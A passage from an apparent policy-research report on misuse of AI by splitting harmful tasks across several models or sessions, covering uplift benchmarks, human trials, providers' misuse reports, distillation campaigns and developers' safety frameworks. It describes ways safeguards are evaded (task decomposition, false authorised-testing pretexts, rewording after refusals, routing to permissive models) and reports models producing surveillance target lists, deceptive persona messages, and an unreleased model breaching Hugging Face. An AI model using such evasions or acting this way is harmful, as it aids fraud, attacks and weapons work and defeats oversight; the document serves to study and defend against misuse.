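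An outside auditor could be well placed to notice splitting, since it could compare a company's computing bills with the training runs the company had reported. Whether auditors will do this depends on standards that don't exist yet. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, are not among the six. An auditor would also normally examine only its client's records, so it might not learn what another company had contributed to a model.

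Company-wide rules can also miss work that unrelated firms share. If three firms with different owners each spend $400 million on successive stages of training one model, the total is $1.2 billion, but each firm is far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested limit. Adding up affiliates' spending doesn't help, because none of the firms controls another.

Lawmakers could treat firms that agree to develop a model together as one developer. American securities law has a similar rule for investors who agree to act together, which combines their shares to determine whether they must disclose their holdings. Regulators would have to prove that the firms had an agreement, but a project of this size would probably leave a record of contracts and payments. Few developers would want to hand an expensive model to an independent company just to avoid a safety report.

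The case is harder when the firms have no agreement. A firm can download an open-weight model and continue training it without contacting the original developer. Adding the two firms' spending together would be unfair, since neither chose to work with the other. A rule that counts all the training behind each model, whoever did it, would work better here, provided it also makes someone responsible for the result.

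## Whether several models together help a misuser more than one

Controls on chips and company spending don't affect a person who combines answers from two chatbots. How serious that is depends on how much the second model adds. Several research groups have tried to measure this by giving harmful tasks to single models and to combinations of models, then counting how often each succeeded.

### What to compare

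Suppose a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them together complete 40% of a set of harmful tasks. This figure means little without the weak model's own score on the same tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift as the difference between the two:

misuse uplift = success rate with both models − success rate with the weak model alone

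If the weak and strong models together complete 40% of the tasks and the weak model alone completes 35%, the uplift is 5 points. Subtracting the strong model's score instead would be misleading, because the strong model may score zero by refusing everything. The uplift would then look like 40 points, even though the misuser could already complete 35% of the tasks with the weak model.

Dividing a task can also make it easier for a single model. A fair test therefore gives the same divided task to each model alone. If the pair scores 40% and the weak model scores 38% by answering every part itself, the strong model's answers added only 2 points. If the strong model answers every part and does as well as the pair, its safeguards have still failed, but the misuser didn't need a second model.

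### The first demonstration

Jones and colleagues made these comparisons with models available in 2024. In their main test, a model had to write a program that did a given job but contained a particular security flaw. The test's 300 items paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, with Opus the most capable and Haiku the least.

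| Weak model | Strong model | Weak model alone | Weak model alone, task divided | Both models | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 40.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
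| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Haiku | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | −1.0 points |

The pair in the first row succeeded 43% of the time, but neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Opus never succeeded alone, even with the task divided, because it nearly always refused. Dividing the task barely helped Llama 2 70B when it worked alone, so almost all of the gain came from using two different models.

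Other pairs gained much less. Llama 2 13B was probably too weak to do even its own share of the work. Mixtral could already complete a quarter of the tasks, and help from Opus added 6 points. That gain could be due to chance, because the standard error is about 2.6 points for each of Mixtral's two scores and about 3.7 points for the difference between them. With Haiku, Mixtral did slightly worse than it had alone.

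The choice of weak model mattered far more than the choice of strong model. Opus and Llama 2 70B together had a success rate of 42.7%. Replacing Opus with Haiku lowered it to 39.0%, while replacing Llama 2 70B with the 13B version lowered it to 4.0%. A developer that tests its new model with only one especially weak model could therefore find almost no uplift and wrongly conclude that combinations are harmless.

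Jones and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4, to judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because they had about 12,000 outputs to check and thought experts would cost too much. Some of the researchers themselves struggled to judge the programs without AI help. Random mistakes by GPT-4 are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but its judgments may have been biased in favor of programs that looked professional.

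In a test with images, the researchers judged the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them. The task was to produce a realistic nude image of a person in an unlikely setting. The pair of models succeeded 30% of the time and neither model alone more than 2%, so the effect doesn't depend on an AI judge. The gain was smaller in a test with 130 hacking tasks, again judged by GPT-4, where Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with Opus.

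### Harder questions that strong models refuse

Brown and colleagues pointed out that newer strong models don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, so someone who wants help with such a task can just ask for it. To measure uplift properly, Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models can't answer and that strong models could answer but refuse to.

Such questions were rare. The researchers started with 4,800 candidates written by an AI model. Several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and models with good refusal training refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, were also too hard for the weak models.

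The last of these steps suggests that refusals often give little protection. The filter removed more than nine in ten of the refused questions because weak models answered them correctly too often. The questions were multiple-choice, so the models could sometimes guess, but pure guessing would have removed only a little over a third. A misuser could therefore have got a fair amount of help from a weak model alone on most of the questions that strong models refused.

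On the 50 remaining questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 1.3% when the researchers asked it directly. When they divided the questions and used GPT-5 together with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the score rose to between 45.3% and 50.6%, depending on how well they divided them.

The misuse uplift was about 20 to 26 points, smaller than the jump from 1% to 51%. GPT-5's direct score is far below the 25% that guessing among four options would give, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The uplift is measured instead from Qwen's score alone, which was close to 25%. When Qwen answered all the parts of the divided questions itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 12 to 23 points beyond the gain from dividing the questions.

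A correction for guessing makes the result easier to interpret. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among four options, then:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 50.6% corresponds to answering about 34% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 33% to about 11%. That is a real improvement, but the pair still had to guess on about two-thirds of the questions.

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most reliably. Brown and colleagues also tried several jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusal training. With the best one, GPT-5 scored only 18.7%, far below its score on divided questions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, the best jailbreak did slightly better than splitting. So misusers will have more reason to split their requests as developers get better at blocking jailbreaks. Even so, GPT-5 answered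 only about half of the parts it received.

### When the weak model is no longer weak

Qwen2.5-7B was a small model even in 2025, and a serious misuser could choose a better one. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four of the best open-weight models of the time. One of them, Qwen3-235B, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, so the uplift was zero. That was well above the 51% that GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B reached together.

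GPT-5 added 10 points to the score of Qwen2.5-72B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points even to Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, partly because it had refused many of the questions on its own. A misuser could also remove those refusals by training Llama further.

These results don't show that uplift disappears as open-weight models improve. The researchers chose questions that were hard for small models, so it isn't surprising that a much larger one could answer most of them. Questions too hard for Qwen3-235B might show a large uplift again. Uplift depends on whether the best safeguarded models can do dangerous tasks that the best unsafeguarded ones can't, and this changes with every major release.

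The benchmark is also small. It has only 50 questions, so a score near 50% could easily shift by 7 points on another set of the same kind. No expert confirmed the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as correct when strong models agreed on it. They also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions, where the gain was smaller, partly because strong models refused fewer of them. Each of these questions is worth almost 7 points, so the cybersecurity result is only a rough indication.

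### Larger models give more useful parts

A stronger model might be more useful to a misuser even if it refuses every openly harmful request, because it answers the harmless-looking parts better. Liao and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity. They changed only the model that answered the parts, and kept the same parts and the same model for combining the answers. Four AI judges then compared the combined answers in pairs and chose the more useful one of each pair.

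Within two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the larger models generally gave more useful answers than the smallest. The eight models in the study answered about 90% of the parts without any sign of refusal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of refusal most often, but in most of those cases it still gave some useful information. Its combined results were among the most useful, so partial refusals may falsely reassure a developer.

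But the judges often disagreed. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen3 model, all four chose the same winner in only 20.5% of cases. Their agreement was 0.07 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the ranking of those two models is very uncertain. The judges usually agreed more when they compared the smallest and largest models in a family. At least three chose the same winner in 84% of cases for Gemma 3 and 96% for Qwen3.

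Liao and colleagues didn't ask the models for the harmful goals directly, and they didn't measure what the combining model could do without help. Their study can therefore rank models by how useful their contributions are, but it can't measure how much misuse uplift any of them provides. When the judges scored each result separately, even a 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 0.85 out of 1. Either the goals were easy or the judges were generous, and both possibilities make it harder to say how much a strong model adds.

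### A bound on the risk from combined answers

Liao and colleagues also proved a theorem about the link between a model's training data and the risk from combining its answers. Suppose a person asks k harmless-looking questions in separate chats and combines the answers. The theorem uses three quantities:

- R is the probability that the combined answers produce something forbidden.
- R* is the same probability if the answers come from a perfect imitation of the training data instead of the model.
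- Δ is the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts such answers, on average, than the perfect imitation would.

The theorem states that:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

The proof adds up the differences between the model and the perfect imitation. Each answer contributes Δ on average, and the chats are independent, so k answers contribute kΔ. Combining the answers can't make this total larger. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a total difference of kΔ means the probabilities differ by at most √(kΔ/2).

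With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02:

√(5 × 0.02 / 2) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

If R* is 0.60, the model's risk must be between 0.38 and 0.82. If R* is 0.10, the lower limit is below zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum risk.

A larger model usually has a smaller Δ, so its risk must be closer to R*. If a smaller model's risk was above R*, getting closer would reduce it, so the bound doesn't prove that larger models are more dangerous. The theorem also doesn't determine how large R* is, and the experiments didn't estimate it for any chatbot. R* may be close to zero if the training data don't contain the pieces of a dangerous answer.

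The bound is also much weaker for long answers. Δ applies to a whole answer, so a model that is worse by 0.02 on each token has a Δ of about 2 for an answer of 100 tokens. With five such answers, the bound is about 2.2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Refusal training weakens the bound further by deliberately moving a model away from its training data. The theorem explains how better prediction could make combined answers more dangerous, but a developer can't use it to work out how dangerous a particular model is.

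### Tests on 2026 models

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models, including several released that year, before proposing a way to detect this kind of misuse. The two harmful goals were a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, and a run counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the goal required. On average, the models succeeded in 18.7% of runs when given the whole task in one request, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a separate session.

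Splitting the task therefore still worked on newer models and doubled the success rate, though success did not rise meaningfully for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which suggests that the models no longer recognised the task's purpose.

Each run used models from only one family, so the study doesn't test whether mixing families works better. It suggests that a misuser may not need to mix them, at least for these two goals, if one company's model can't remember what it answered in the previous session. Isak and Dressman thought sending each part to the least careful model might work better, but they didn't try it. They also didn't test a weak model without safeguards, which might have managed the same tasks. The results confirm that splitting a task is dangerous but don't update the uplift figures from Jones and Brown.

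### From test scores to real harm

A test score indicates real harm most directly when the output being tested is itself harmful. A phishing email, for example, can be sent as soon as the model writes it. The biology questions indicate harm much less directly, because someone who picks the right option out of four may be unable to do anything with the answer.

Automatic grading widens the gap. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted serious mistakes in answers about dangerous chemistry to see whether AI graders would notice. A common method, which checks for expected technical terms, caught only 10.5% of them. A better method, which compares each answer with others, caught 50.9%. It agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 88% of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have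 matched the experts 72% of the time. AI judges can therefore rank answers fairly well and still miss an error that would make the whole procedure fail.

Trials with people avoid some of these problems, though they usually measure uplift differently, by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little biology experience worked on difficult problems at a computer. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On many of the tasks, the models did better without a person than with one, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of those with AI gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. For this kind of work, a misuser may often not need a second model to get round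 refusals.

Laboratory work gave a different result. In a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 beginners spent eight weeks on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Half could use any combination of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet.

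So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Of the other studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), some found no significant benefit and one found a 2.5-fold improvement. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, which fits both trials.

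The tests with models are good evidence that a combination can do harmful tasks that its members can't or won't do alone, but poor evidence of how many more people would succeed in causing harm. The 43% and 51% results came from particular pairs on tasks that researchers selected, and other pairs gained little or nothing. Neither figure is the chance that a real attack succeeds.

Neither trial with people isolates the value of combining models, because every participant given AI could use several models. A better trial would give one group only a weak model without safeguards, another only a strong model with safeguards, and a third both models. If the third group did no better than the first, developers would have little reason to worry about combinations for that kind of task, even if the pairs had scored well in automatic tests.

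## What reports of real misuse show about the use of several providers

Tests can measure what a misuser might gain from a second model, but not whether real misusers use one. Most of the evidence on that comes from AI companies' own reports about accounts they have banned. The cases are of roughly three kinds: some people use several models for different stages of an operation, some ask one company's model for parts that each look harmless, and some lie about what the whole task is for. Remembering earlier requests helps a company notice a split task, but doesn't help much against a convincing lie.

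### Several models for different stages

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use more than one model. For example, a propaganda operation that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write prompts for video-generation models. Chinese-speaking users who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT also asked how DeepSeek's models could automate more of the work. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went on to use DeepSeek this way.

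People often use a second model for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a person in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false news stories promoting a political party, along with 1,500 descriptions of pictures. Claude can't make pictures, so another company's model probably made them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles for African news sites with ChatGPT and apparently used Google's Gemini for an image.

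The largest example is a Chinese studio's network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages for these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for real people the studio had hired, and an image model edited the profile pictures. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, so the fraud wasn't visible in any one conversation. Claude's own messages deceived the users, so the case differs somewhat from the combination Jones and colleagues warned about, in which the strong model does only harmless work.

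In another case, people turned to a second model because the first refused. In May 2026, Anthropic's misuse filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Such research can also help with vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

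People can also respond to a refusal by switching to a weaker model from the same company. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models' help was mainly clerical.

In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operators' own computers, but OpenAI didn't establish which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in this campaign. The posts OpenAI found attracted little attention,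 and the most popular meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views.

In 2024 OpenAI stopped an influence operation that it called "A2Z". The next year Anthropic exposed another operation, which OpenAI linked to the same actor. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* took this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. But the dates would also fit an actor that moved to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts, which would mean it replaced one provider with another rather than splitting work between them.

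### One model asked for harmless-looking parts

An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to develop spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were obviously malicious. It refused less consistently when the actor broke the projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. The case supports Isak and Dressman's finding that splitting work helps misusers, but it doesn't show how much, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests. Anthropic saw the actor build and test these tools, but not use them on anyone.

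OpenAI describes a similar case. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer any ability not available from public sources. The developer used only a few accounts and returned to the same code in several conversations, which should have made the requests easier to connect.

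A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

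People who misuse AI don't always split their work carefully. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to look for goods that European export controls kept out of Russia. Searching for suppliers, asking for prices and drafting tender documents are routine office tasks, and Anthropic says this makes such cases especially hard to spot. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the plan as a way around the controls.

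Harmless-looking questions can also together help someone do harm, even if that person didn't deliberately split up the task. On 1 January 2025, a man blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, and some of his questions were unremarkable on their own, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He may have asked each question when it occurred to him.

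### False pretexts without splitting

The security company CrowdStrike could see more of some attacks than any AI provider, because four hacking groups had left their own servers open to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's article of 21 October on what CrowdStrike found there. The attacks took place between May and August. One group targeted healthcare in Argentina and broke into at least 15 organisations. Another broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, and a third, less skilled group broke into several Indonesian government sites.

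All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the attack was an authorised security test. This is plausible because many organisations pay experts to try to break into their systems. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and took advantage of differences between the models' safeguards. In almost all cases they used older models. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said the attacks relied on common security problems that the victims could have fixed, and used no new vulnerabilities.

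The false claim of permission seems to have mattered more in these attacks than splitting the work. One group had an AI agent direct another, but people also divide work to finish it faster, without trying to hide its purpose. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use teams of autonomous AI agents. Such teams produce many small requests whether or not anyone is trying to evade a safeguard. In CrowdStrike's cases, a provider that combined all the requests would have seen an attack on a computer system, but would still have had to find out whether the system's owner had agreed to it.

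Google has also reported people posing as students or researchers to get information that Gemini would otherwise withhold. Others rephrase the request. Two users got around Claude's refusals without needing a second provider. One, whom Anthropic banned, was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake social media accounts. When Claude refused a request, this user negotiated milder wording and continued towards the same goal. The other, a user in China with links to the security services, asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

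### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some companies use large numbers of accounts to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which is a normal technique when the model's owner allows it. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it secretly, without permission and on an industrial scale. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

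| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

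The daily averages assume that the first two totals cover all three months. The order by daily average differs from the order by total because DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's but comes from a much shorter period.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fake accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 per account, which a software developer's automated assistant might also reach on a busy day. A per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign would therefore also affect some honest customers.

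The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the resulting conversations.

Other American companies have the same problem. Zhipu also targeted the best model of another leading US developer, which Anthropic doesn't name. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google found more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy Gemini's reasoning, and that Google's systems countered them automatically. Google (2026) says such attempts come from private companies all over the world, so they aren't limited to Chinese companies.

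Anthropic has responded by banning accounts, building filters that recognise attempts to copy its models, and showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. It also tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts, so it can act against all of them together. These measures have had mixed success so far. When Anthropic banned one set of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, because the safeguards made the results too poor. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and the other American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

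These campaigns matter for safety because a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the copy can still gain dangerous abilities, even if the copied conversations contain little about dangerous subjects. The counts and accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with all seven companies. The counts measure how much text the companies collected, which doesn't show how much it improved their models.

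### Why the published cases can't show how common this is

Each AI company sees only its own part of an operation. Anthropic can see someone using its model to write propaganda, but it needs outside evidence to learn where the text went and whether anyone read it. Axios reported that Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said investigators get "just a glimpse" of what people are doing when they use several models.

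It isn't always clear which company's model someone is using. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, so people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model got Claude's answers. A criminal group sold cheap access to "Claude" that came from another model. Other criminals use stolen accounts. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's September report in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud system and switched on AI services there. To the provider, requests like these can appear to come from an honest customer.

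The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It has also analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this sample leaves out any accounts it didn't catch.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful operations and 100 of them, or 10%, use several providers. A company catches half of the 900 operations that use one provider, but only a tenth of the others, because it sees less of them:

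caught: 450 with one provider, 10 with several (2% of the total)

The company then publishes 8 of the 10 because they are unusual, but only 18 of the 450:

published: 18 with one provider, 8 with several (31% of the total)

The true share is 10%, but it is 2% among the operations the company caught and 31% among those it published. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct for them.

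Outside investigators have different blind spots. According to CyberInsider, the September report from Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on Google's own platforms. Those investigations can reveal misuse that no AI company noticed, but only if someone discovers the break-in. CrowdStrike could see which models the four groups it studied used, whoever made them, so its evidence on the use of several models is unusually good. But those groups were careless enough to leave their servers open, and more careful groups may behave differently.

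The reports show that all three kinds of misuse happen, and that some people go to another model when one refuses. Their counts are minimums, if the companies have identified the culprits correctly. The reports can't show what share of misusers rely on several providers, or whether that share is growing. OpenAI's impression that it is growing may be right, but companies may also have become better at noticing misuse that spans several providers.

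The reports also don't measure misuse uplift, because they don't show how well the same person would have done with only the weaker model. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone did with AI than they could have done without it.

A better estimate would use a sample of accounts that weren't chosen because they looked suspicious. Anthropic took a step toward this when it reviewed 30 days of activity that it linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company could go further by reviewing a random sample of all its accounts and publishing how many showed signs of each kind of misuse. The sample would probably have to be very large, since serious misuse is presumably rare, and the company still wouldn't see what the same people asked other companies' models.

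## Whether one provider's refusal matters when another will answer

The substitution argument is that if another model is equally good, costs no more and doesn't refuse, a company that blocks a harmful request moves the misuse without preventing it.

The main argument that a refusal still matters is that the other model is often not as good. It may be weaker, slower or more expensive, or the person may not know how to run it. Each obstacle makes some people give up and leaves others with a worse tool.

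Suppose 100 people want help with a fraud, and 40 of them would succeed with the first company's model. The company refuses, so 30 people give up. The other 70 switch to a model that works for 30% of them:

frauds without the refusal: 100 × 0.40 = 40

frauds after the refusal: 70 × 0.30 = 21

The refusal prevented 19 frauds, almost half, even though most people went to a second model. If nobody had given up and the second model had worked as well as the first, the refusal would have prevented none.

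These figures may overstate how much a refusal prevents, because people who give up at the first obstacle are probably the least likely to succeed anyway. A person can also keep using the first model for the parts it will answer and take only the rest to another model, as in the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested.

The benefit of a refusal also depends on how many other companies refuse. Suppose ten equally good chatbots could help with a task, and a person tries three at random before giving up. If five of the ten refuse, only 8% of people get three refusals. That share rises to 47% if eight refuse, 70% if nine do, and 100% if all ten do. The ninth company to refuse stops far more people than the fifth. But if people can read on a forum which chatbot is the most permissive, they will go straight to it, and only the tenth company's refusal makes much difference.

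### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. It is sensible to measure this, because a developer gains little by refusing to explain what any library book on the subject explains, and the refusal annoys honest users.

Each release changes the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose that before any of ten companies releases a new model, experts expect 100 serious cyberattacks a year. Each company considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the number expected at the time, and each release adds exactly 10%.

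| Release | Attacks expected before | Attacks added | Attacks expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2nd | 110 | 11 | 121 |
| 5th | 146 | 15 | 161 |
| 10th | 236 | 24 | 259 |

Together, the ten releases add 159 attacks a year, although all ten passed the same test and no company added more than 24. The number of attacks the test allows also rises with each release, so the tenth company may add more than twice as many as the first.

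Continuing to compare with the original 100 would keep the total from passing 110, but the first company would use up the whole allowance and the second would have to hold back a model that was no worse. Sharing the allowance fairly would require someone with authority over all ten.

Even after the tenth release, if the models are good substitutes for each other, withdrawing any one of them would prevent hardly any attacks because its users would switch to another. Each company could truthfully say that its own model makes little difference, although withdrawing all ten would prevent 159 attacks a year.

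Some developers already use a fixed comparison when they decide whether a model is dangerous. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one test is whether a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, so the result doesn't become more reassuring just because competitors have released similar models. But when OpenAI's internal advisers judge whether its safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, and that baseline moves as competitors release new models.

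### What developers promise if a competitor is less careful

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish frameworks for handling the most severe risks, and all three deal with the possibility that a competitor takes fewer precautions.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards against that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support this.

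Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The promise to stay ahead of the competitor is weak on its own, because it measures OpenAI against whichever company is least careful. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still keep that promise. The condition about overall risk provides the real protection, but it has the same problem as the ten releases if several companies apply it one after another.

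The clause may not last, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring of its most capable models, which uses roughly 20% more computing (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A competitor that skips such monitoring avoids the extra computing, which is part of why companies worry about taking precautions that others don't.

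Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes other public models a factor in ordinary release decisions. When the company judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers, among other things, how capable those models are and what safeguards they have. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on this comparison or to stay more careful than the competitor. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

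In the same framework, Google DeepMind also writes that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. This is a good reason to want common rules, but a company could also use it as an excuse to wait for others to act first.

Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of safety measures that it recommends for the whole industry. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

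Anthropic's reason is a version of the substitution argument. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the old promise was less firm than many people thought.

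Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This third situation is probably the most likely, and a pause would hurt Anthropic the most in it.

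Under the February change, Anthropic still can't use a competitor's lack of misuse filters as a reason to switch off its own. It plans to maintain or strengthen its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and continues partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in its decision to continue, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve.

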